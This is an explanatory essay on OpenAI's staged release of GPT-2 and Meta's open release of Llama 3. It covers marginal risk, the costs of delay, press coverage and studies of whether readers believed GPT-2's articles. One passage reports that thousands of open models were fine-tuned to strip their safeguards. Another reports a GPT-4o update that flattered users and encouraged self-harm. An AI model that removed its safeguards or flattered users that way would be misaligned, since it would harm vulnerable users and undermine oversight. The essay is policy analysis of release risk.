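# The staged release of GPT-2 and the open release of Llama 3: were the decisions justified, and what followed

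## Ways of releasing a language model, and how to judge the choice

GPT-2 and Llama 3 are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared misuse, which critics thought was an overreaction. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 3 in 2024 for anyone to download because it believed openness leads to better and safer products. Its critics thought the company was giving away something it could never recall.

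Journalists often remember GPT-2 as the AI that was too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) appeared on 5 November, the day OpenAI released the full model after a nine-month delay. OpenAI had published the smallest of four versions on 14 February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns, a rough measure of its size). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion (1.5B) in November. Meta never withheld Llama 3, and the dispute was over whether it should have. It published the 8B and 70B versions on 18 April 2024, while the largest was still in training. The 405B version followed on 23 July under the name Llama 3.1, the same day as Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

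### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, a computer runs the model over a large amount of text, compares each guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that later guesses improve slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Meta (2024) reported training Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When training ends, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or alter the model.

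Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning in which trainers give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining. GPT-2 had no safety training, since OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word. Meta released Llama 3 in two forms, one straight from pre-training and one fine-tuned for safety and for following instructions.

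Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning one whose weights are already available costs a small fraction of that. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests, and others can use it to remove those refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that with enough data and effort, fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

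### What a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from total secrecy to total openness. Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and later joined the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Readers need only three terms to follow the arguments over GPT-2 and Llama 3.

With hosted access, people use a model on the developer's servers, through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay private. The developer can log requests, block accounts and replace the model at any time. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for download. The more familiar term "open source" also implies open data, open code and a permissive licence, which Llama models do not have. In a staged release, the developer publishes a family of models over time, from smallest to largest, with a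 review between steps.

Hosted access is the only form of release that a developer can reverse. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies already on private machines keep working and their owners can pass them on.

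Even hosted access is reversible only while the weights stay secret. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Rivals can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a method called distillation.

Staged release, as OpenAI practiced it, is a series of irreversible steps with a chance to stop before each one. After releasing the 355M version of GPT-2, OpenAI could not take it back, but it could still withhold the 774M version. Withholding it gave OpenAI less control than it appeared to, because an early release also reveals information that helps others build larger models. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) conceded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published a small version, motivated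 people could build the large one themselves.

### Reasonable beforehand, right afterwards

People who argue about these releases often fail to separate whether the developer decided reasonably, on the evidence it had or could have gathered at the time, from whether later events supported the decision. OpenAI separated these questions in its first announcement, where it called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". This position is coherent because a developer can act sensibly on a risk that never materialises, or take a reckless chance that happens to cause no harm.

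Whether a release was justified depends on what the developer tested, whom it consulted and what it could foresee. In May 2019, for example, OpenAI listed the factors behind its second release of GPT-2: how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what uses it had seen and what unseen uses experts inferred, and how much demand there was for good purposes. Assessing what followed requires the later record of harm, benefit and imitation, which a developer doesn't have at the time of release.

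This is a version of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime. A release decision also affects what evidence becomes available. If OpenAI withholds a model and nobody misuses it, the lack of misuse does not show whether the model was harmless or the withholding worked.

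### Marginal risk

A language model can help someone write a fraudulent email, but so can a word processor, so the useful measure of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it for open models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and from organisations that favour or publish open models, including Meta, but the concept has spread well beyond those groups. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for openness.

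Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could absorb the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but cannot establish by itself that open models raise the risk.

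In one of their worked cases, software that hunts for security holes, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. In another, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill produce them on an ordinary laptop, where no company could refuse the request. Both judgments apply to the models of early 2024, and the first in particular could change as models improve.

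The weak point of marginal risk is its baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several options, including unaided human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. OpenAI's researchers used the last of these in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), where they compared gpt-oss with models that included the already downloadable DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. They gave this comparison extra importance because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights. But that kind of baseline rises with every release. Each model can add a small, acceptable amount of risk while the total reaches a level nobody would have accepted in one step. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and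 Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same objection to baselines that include the riskiest AI already available.

Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so an estimate of marginal risk should give the added harm in absolute terms. Few estimates do this, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

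GPT-2 and Llama 3 had very different baselines. In February 2019, the alternatives to GPT-2 were human writers and cruder text generators. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, many competing models were already available. *Llama 3.1-405B*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the model a score of 128 on Epoch's capability index, the same as a model that OpenAI had offered through hosted access since May. Llama added little for people whose requests OpenAI would have served anyway, but a good deal more for those who needed to remove the safeguards or work unobserved.

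### A reckoning for delay

Marginal risk covers only one side of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say plainly that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, nor count what the world loses when a developer keeps a model back. A rough inequality can put those pieces together. It comes from none of the works cited here and serves only as an aid to comparing the cases. Holding a model back pays if

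T × (h − b) + V > C

T is the number of months for which withholding the model makes a difference. This period ends when someone else publishes an equivalent model, regardless of the developer's plans. The sum excludes harm and benefit after that date because they would occur either way. The marginal risk, expressed as a rate, is h, the harm that publishing the model would add each month, and b is the monthly benefit that users go without. V is the value of any preparation the delay allows, such as building detectors for machine-written text or warning likely targets. C is the damage that withholding does to trust and norms, for example when researchers cannot check the developer's claims or a habit of secrecy spreads.

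In this example, which uses invented numbers, publication adds 3 units of harm and 2 units of benefit a month, preparation is worth 4 units in all, and the drawbacks of withholding total 10. If the delay holds for nine months, the left side is 9 × (3 − 2) + 4 = 13, which is more than 10, so the delay is worthwhile. If another group publishes an equivalent after five months, the left side is 5 × 1 + 4 = 9, and the delay is not worthwhile. The break-even point is six months. If publication instead adds 2 units of harm and 3 units of benefit a month, each month of delay does net damage, and a nine-month delay is worthwhile only if preparation is worth more than 19.

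The developer does not control T. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish the result, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first. A rival shortens T less by hosting a model than by releasing its weights, because a host can still refuse requests and close accounts.

V should be estimated generously for a different reason. A developer that waits can still publish next month, using what it has learned, but publication can't be undone. This favours some delay whenever testing is likely to teach something, but it matters very little if the developer doesn't use the time to test. OpenAI also hoped its experiment would start a useful discussion of when to publish. If it did, that benefit reduces C and could even make it negative.

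The sum is limited because a single average for h obscures the difference between a steady trickle of spam and a small chance of a catastrophe. People who fear the catastrophe will reject any figure that hides that risk. Only T can be clearly traced, through publication dates. The other terms require judgement, and most disagreements about GPT-2 and Llama 3 are about one of them.

### Why misuse of downloaded models goes uncounted

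Open weights obscure h more than any of the other quantities. A company offering hosted access has a log of what people asked and which account asked it, so it can search for fraud and publish what it finds. The developer of a downloadable model has no such log. People run the weights on their own computers, on rented cloud machines or through specialist hosting firms, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer doesn't see any of this use by default. Hosting firms at least know which models they run and might cooperate, but nobody monitors use on private computers.

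The evidence therefore comes from outsiders: security investigators, journalists, researchers and people who read public forums. OpenAI relied on such evidence for GPT-2 because it could not see how people used the versions it had published. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled people with a grudge or some curiosity, moderately skilled programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed operations. People in the lower two tiers often discuss their plans in public. Groups in the top tier seldom do, although Solaiman and colleagues thought them the most likely to have both the means and the motive. Searching forums therefore finds the least skilled abusers first. When it published the full model, OpenAI admitted that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

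Other signals help only slightly. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which records who took a copy but does not control what happens to it afterwards. Users' descriptions of the modified models they post on sharing sites can reveal an abusive purpose. However, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of sexual imagery made without consent and of child abuse material, warns that these descriptions are easy to falsify and disappear when a model moves to a private channel. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a model's output, can become undetectable after ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues.

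A tally of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and a poor way to compare an open model with a hosted one. A company that searches its logs and reports honestly will show more abuse than a developer with no logs to search, even if the true amounts are equal. Benefits are undercounted too. A clinic might run Llama 3 on its own machines to keep patient records private, and a fraudster might run it privately to avoid detection. Meta can't observe either use, and its download figures don't distinguish between them.

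## OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in February 2019

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of GPT, a model OpenAI published in 2018. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much text. The text came from 8 million web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI kept only links with a score of at least three from users, a rough sign that people had found the page interesting.

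A model that only predicts the next word can produce long texts. A user types an opening, known as a prompt, and the model gives every possible next word a probability. The computer picks one of the few most likely words at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt for OpenAI's best-known sample was two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report that included a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

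OpenAI acknowledged that it chose its GPT-2 samples by hand. It usually took a few tries to get a good one. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI said about half the samples were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly. Some samples repeated themselves or changed subject abruptly, and a few described fires burning under water. The figure of one half seems to have been an impression, since OpenAI reported no count and did not define "reasonable".

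OpenAI also ran GPT-2 on standard tests without training it for any of them. Several of these tests use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on a long stretch of earlier text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people manage roughly 1 to 2. The gain in accuracy on the same test was much smaller, from 59% to 63%, where people score above 95%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.5. GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some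 degree, though OpenAI described those scores as far from the best available.

### The announcement of 14 February

OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest of its four models, which it then said had 117 million parameters. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, notes that the small model came with a common open-source licence and an added request to use GPT-2 responsibly and disclose when it had produced a text. Shevlane doubts that a court could enforce the request and knows of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce it.

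OpenAI listed four ways in which people might misuse a system like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money

OpenAI described each misuse in a single line, without saying who was likely to attempt it, how much cheaper GPT-2 would make it, or what defences already existed. It also listed four benefits: writing assistants, better conversational programs, translation, and speech recognition. It came closest to demonstrating a misuse when it mentioned that it could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then prompt it to write a review with a chosen star rating and product category.

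OpenAI said it withheld the model because of the risk that it would be used to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale". It called its approach an experiment in responsible disclosure, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with long-running debates about what to publish. It had written in its charter the year before that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. OpenAI had doubts about the decision and expected that others could copy the model, but it hoped the delay would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to say more in six months.

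In February OpenAI set no date or condition for publishing the full model. It announced its plan for a staged release only in May, so critics in February were responding to what looked like a permanent refusal.

### How OpenAI reached the decision

Some of the thinking behind the decision predated GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, asked whether developers should sometimes delay or withhold research for security reasons, but left the question open. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 decision. One of the report's authors at OpenAI told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that acting on them was harder.

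Shevlane's other interviews show how informal the risk assessment was. Staff spent much of 2018 trying out the model and showing people its output. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described it to others as "deep fakes for text", a reference to AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body. Some of those people urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, then alarmed colleagues by posting the samples and noting which ones had come on the first try.

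Cameron and a colleague also said the decision was partly symbolic. Cameron thought norms had to start changing while the effort would still "seem like a big joke", because it would be too late to start once models were dangerous. Competition was also a factor. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting potential uses. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon announce the same ability without warning of the risks, and wanted to frame the subject first. These recollections date from a year or more later and come from people with a reason to defend the choice, but they include motives less flattering than the one OpenAI gave publicly.

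### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so a wave of articles appeared together on 14 February. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The phrase "too dangerous to make public" does not appear in OpenAI's post, which refers only to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* identified the phrase as Wired's interpretation.

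Other outlets used the word "release". Gizmodo's headline, which ended "Claims It Made a Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Release", presented the judgement as OpenAI's own. TechCrunch's headline on 17 February used the phrase "considered too dangerous", and TechRadar's was *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. Neither headline attributed this judgement to anyone.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it lacked evidence that the model was safe. That is a weaker position than "too dangerous", which implies that somebody had found a danger. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it did not know this model to be dangerous but was not sure that it was safe, and that its concern was with text generators in general. VentureBeat reported that Brundage and fellow OpenAI researcher Amanda Askell said on a panel that month that they weren't highly confident people would use the model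 more for good than for harm.

OpenAI still helped to create the impression. Its policy director, Jack Clark, explained the press strategy on the day of the announcement in an 80,000 Hours interview on *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil. Most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had done so because it knew journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage. Clark also compared the technology to deepfakes in remarks to The Verge (reproduced by The Lowdown Blog, 2019), noting that people had used openly released face-swapping software to make pornography without the subjects' consent. That comparison could easily have led reporters to think GPT-2 was a known hazard.

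### Whether GPT-2 was new, and whether anyone could misuse it

Many specialists thought GPT-2 too ordinary to justify secrecy. One researcher joked on Twitter that it must be dangerous because its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 0.8 below the old record. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton (2019) called it good work of a kind that any of tens of labs might produce within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding it. The basic risk was not new, since Lipton had trained a network in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

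Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* by citing the much larger improvement on LAMBADA. Both figures were correct. LAMBADA is the more relevant test because a fake article has to stay consistent over many sentences, but neither test measures whether readers believe what a model writes. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, agreed that GPT-2 involved no major advance in method, but argued that the hard step in technology is often showing that something can be done at all. Specialists were unimpressed, but every layperson Howard had spoken to was stunned.

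In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, accepted that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models but denied that a malicious person could use its output directly. Even the showpiece sample about unicorns contradicts itself. The animals have a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next, and a discovery that is news in the prompt soon becomes a mystery two centuries old. Zhang added that an absurd prompt makes absurd writing harder to notice. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had judged the model's unselected output from the wrong web page, Zhang issued a correction conceding that the unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones than Zhang had thought.

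Zelikman argued that GPT-2 didn't need to stay consistent over a whole article to be dangerous. The danger was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Somebody had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with comments in favour of ending its net neutrality rules, and people recognised the fakes because they used almost the same wording. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments on any subject. Zelikman argued that fake news doesn't need to be coherent either, if readers look for little more than a restatement of the headline. Brundage similarly stressed to 80,000 Hours that GPT-2 could write at a superhuman rate and scale.

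In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe argued that cheap text of human quality could let groups too poor to hire thousands of writers run large campaigns, and let governments that already hire them run larger ones. His account of how harm might arise is sound, but it depends on a better generator than GPT-2. If half the samples on familiar topics were unusable, someone had to read and sort them, and neither side estimated whether that was cheaper than paying people to write. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chip maker Nvidia, thought the worry premature. "We're still very far away from the risks," she told Axios in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019).

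### Whether openness would protect people better

Zhang argued for publication by distinguishing destructive technology from deceptive technology. Knowing about nuclear weapons will not save anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict the materials. But deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know about it. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew that photographs could lie, but thirty years of Photoshop have done little damage because everyone knows what it can do. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text too.

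Zelikman doubted that the comparison held. People use pictures mostly to support a claim, but they make the claim itself in words, and they can't distrust all writing without giving something up. If websites verified every user, people would lose their anonymity. If readers trusted only people they know, open forums would become pointless and echo chambers would get worse. Longer and more complex posts might be harder to fake, but only until the next model. Zhang's argument is also a stronger case for telling the public about GPT-2, which OpenAI had already done, than for publishing the weights. Zhang's answer was that things people build with open software, such as a popular website of computer-generated faces, reach far more people than a research blog.

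Researchers had a better claim to the weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while academics had to rely on a list of dangers that had not been rigorously assessed. Outsiders could not check these dangers or work on defences. Howard likewise thought the only practical way to fight automated disinformation was to use the same tools to detect and counter it, and that a wide community would do this better than a few laboratories.

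To partly address this objection, Zelikman suggested that OpenAI give the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. Askell and Brundage said on the February panel that OpenAI was considering a partnership programme, and it announced one in May. Every extra copy makes a leak more likely, so OpenAI had a reason to choose partners carefully, but this does not explain why reporters got access before researchers. EFF demanded at least access for academics, which OpenAI could have begun to arrange before the announcement without publishing anything.

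### How long a delay could last

Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the original GPT on 8 graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so it would need about 80 processors for the same period. Amazon rented out servers with 8 processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost around $50,000. Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy a machine with 8 processors for about $20,000. Shevlane later estimated the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, so Howard's estimate was about right.

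Howard thought another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy the model, which gave everyone some time to prepare. But the cost would stop only small organisations, and he thought the most serious threat was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on disrupting an election. Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, agreed that those with the most to gain from the model were best able to build their own. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise", which slowed research without a lasting gain in safety.

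Even a short delay can be useful if people use it to prepare. Howard compared a sudden release to a zero-day attack in computer security, in which someone exploits a flaw before its victims have had any warning. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the company that made the software, wait for a fix, and then publish. EFF thought this comparison, which OpenAI had invited by speaking of responsible disclosure, was useless. No company can issue a similar fix for readers' gullibility. Responsible disclosure also ends in publication, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing the full model.

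Zhang suggested that if OpenAI believed in a delay, it should commit to publishing on a fixed day in the near future. Zelikman would have supported that only if he were confident that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in the meantime. He thought a promise to wait for better laws would sound like a threat, and preferred a plain refusal. Zhang's proposal better suited OpenAI's stated aims. OpenAI expected imitation and hoped to gain time, and with a fixed date everyone would have known how much time they had. But OpenAI would also have been committed to publishing even if the evidence gathered in the meantime was bad. It could have avoided that problem by setting a date for deciding whether to publish.

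If withholding the full model would delay access by only a few months, and mainly for people with little money, it could prevent only modest harm. Most of the benefit would then have to come from preparation during the delay, and in February OpenAI had offered little beyond a discussion in six months.

### Publicity and norms

Prominent people accused OpenAI of seeking attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the widely used programming library Keras, called the announcement a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Lipton thought OpenAI's fears might be sincere, but he also thought it habitually publicised immature work by playing up its dangers and had probably orchestrated the coverage.

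OpenAI had planned the coverage, though The Next Web noted that advance emails under embargo are routine. Its motives are harder to establish. Lowe, who had been an intern there in 2017, wrote that a non-profit gains donations from attention and that outsiders could not rule out a wish for influence or money. Lowe believed OpenAI's account because of personal acquaintance with the staff, but that gives other people little reason to believe it. Shevlane points out that any laboratory warning of a new and dangerous ability in its model also claims credit for a new ability, so rivals will hear the warning as a boast. OpenAI's motives don't determine whether its warning was correct, and EFF's complaint that OpenAI had not supported its claims applies whatever those motives were.

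OpenAI's staff put more weight on precedent than on GPT-2 itself. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that researchers had withheld results before, but that OpenAI differed in citing possible misuse as its reason and saying so openly to encourage debate. Askell added that people who disagreed could at least see how OpenAI had reached its decision. Zelikman thought it wise to practise on a case with limited consequences, since a field that waits for a truly dangerous model will have no established habits to rely on. In a conversation that Axios reported, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, cited social media as a warning, saying that the designers of Facebook and Twitter had not considered that they might be changing how people in a democracy talk to each other.

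The same precedent worried EFF. Companies already have commercial reasons to hide their work, and the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to share it. If a respected laboratory could withhold work on safety grounds without proving its case, others could do the same. Anandkumar argued on the February panel that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who have the least access to resources, while malicious people could still copy it.

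Developers lose little by practising caution when the danger is mild, but that is also when a warning is most likely to look foolish later, and people who remember a false alarm may ignore the next one. Lowe and EFF both wanted the field to agree on standards. Lowe proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors, which would have based the norm on a procedure others could use rather than on one laboratory's judgement of its own model. Howard asked on 15 February whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 and answered "I don't know", but soon afterwards told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing and communicated it poorly.

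### What anyone had tested by February 2019

The evidence for GPT-2's abilities was good by the standards of the field. OpenAI reported its test scores, published hundreds of unselected samples and, according to Lowe, stated how many tries each featured sample had taken, which few papers did. OpenAI also found that the samples shared fewer word sequences with the training text than human writing from a test set did, so GPT-2 was not simply copying. Zelikman noted that between 2% and 9% of the WikiText data overlapped with OpenAI's training data. This contaminated the scores somewhat, but not enough to suggest that the general improvement was an illusion.

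OpenAI's case that GPT-2 would cause harm was almost entirely conjecture. It was based on samples of the model's output, the known existence of human disinformation campaigns, and a plausible expectation that cheaper text would mean more of it. OpenAI reported no experiment testing whether people could tell GPT-2's articles from real ones, would change their minds after reading them, or would fall for phishing messages generated by the model. It also did not compare the cost of a campaign with and without GPT-2.

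The critics had little more evidence than OpenAI did. Howard's estimate of the cost of copying the model, calculated from known prices, was the best-supported claim in the debate about the effects of withholding it. Zhang's belief that the public would adapt to fake text rested on an analogy with Photoshop. EFF's prediction that secrecy would spread and OpenAI's hope that restraint would spread were both guesses about how companies would behave.

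OpenAI could have tested in advance whether readers trusted articles written by GPT-2, though it could not have measured how thousands of strangers would use the model. That spring, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI ran such a test on its own news-writing model, in a project that took less than two months. OpenAI had been worrying about its samples since before the 2018 midterm elections. Its uncertainty in February was real and a reason for caution, but it had had time to reduce some of it.

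## Nine months of staged release: what was learned and who copied the model

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps: the 124M model in February 2019, the 355M model in May, the 774M model on 20 August and the full 1.5B model on 5 November. Articles from that spring give different sizes because OpenAI first announced the three smaller models as 117M, 345M and 762M, and later corrected the counts.

OpenAI used the smaller models to judge what the larger ones might do. Solaiman and colleagues explain that language models tend to write more coherently as they grow, so OpenAI could watch how people used one size, and test the next, before deciding whether to continue. This approach assumes that a larger model does the same things better, and that doubling the size doesn't produce an ability nobody could have predicted from the smaller model. The assumption was reasonable for GPT-2 because all four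 versions had the same design and training text, and no test had shown such an ability.

### The reasons at each step

Along with the weights it released in May, OpenAI published texts from all four models, a sample of GPT-2's training data and a simple program for telling the two apart. Outsiders could therefore study the full model's writing and train detectors on it nearly six months before they could download the model. This was one of the more useful things OpenAI did during the delay, because it helped defenders and was of almost no use to spammers.

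When OpenAI released the 774M model in August, it reported that readers found GPT-2's articles almost as convincing as newspaper articles and that detection was difficult. It wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. But it had found little evidence of misuse, and people were using the smaller versions in helpful programs that complete code or correct grammar. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model changed its mind. This was closer to a condition for release than anything it had offered in February, though it did not say how much misuse would stop the release.

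By November, other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Holding back GPT-2 could protect hardly anyone once people could download a larger model, so the last weeks of the delay served mainly as a demonstration.

OpenAI also found four outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning. Some partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, while others could only generate text through a secure connection.

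The agreement required partners to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. These partnerships partly answered the complaint from February that reporters had better access than academics, but they covered only four institutions, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. The research was not fully independent, because the Cornell and Middlebury studies appeared as appendices to OpenAI's report and the people who ran them co-wrote that report.

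### Whether readers believed GPT-2's articles

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the experiments that mattered most to the final decision. In their first study, they had each of the three larger models continue the opening paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article 20 times. They chose the three or four most readable versions from each model and asked people to judge them. Readers found the 355M model's articles credible about 66% of the time and those from the 774M and 1.5B models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. One text from the 774M model scored higher than the real one. In August, OpenAI cited results from another group of readers, who found GPT-2's articles credible 72% of the time and the *Times* 83%.

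Choosing the best texts by hand was a fair imitation of an influence operation (an organised, covert effort to sway opinion), because its staff can discard anything that reads badly. But results from hand-picked texts reveal little about a campaign that posts thousands of unchecked ones. Hand-picking also hides differences between models, since the best few of 20 outputs from a weak model may look much like the best few from a strong one.

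Kreps and McCain removed the human editor from their second study, in October. OpenAI generated 300 articles with each model from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and nobody chose among the results. The researchers recruited 200 people for each model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one article and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

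The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. Three answers add up to between 3 and 12, so the simplest way to convert the total to a score is to subtract 2, which gives a range of 1 to 10. If the scores were calculated that way, the average answer rose from about 2.7 out of 4 for the 355M model to just under 3 for the 1.5B model.

Each step up in size roughly doubled the number of parameters. The first doubling added 0.65 to the score, and the second added only 0.19, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 200 readers per model. Slightly more readers did give the full model perfect marks on all three questions, 19 compared with 14 for the 774M model.

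Readers' comments help explain why model size mattered so little. Many noticed errors or missing sources but accepted the article because the story seemed plausible. Accuracy improved more with size than believability did, but believability mattered more to readers. A few were more critical. One pointed out that an article from the 355M model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others suspected fake news, but nobody said that a machine might have written the article.

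These results made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. Anyone could already download the 774M version, and readers found the two models' output almost equally credible. Withholding the full model therefore seemed likely to prevent very little deception, and it would keep researchers from using the model.

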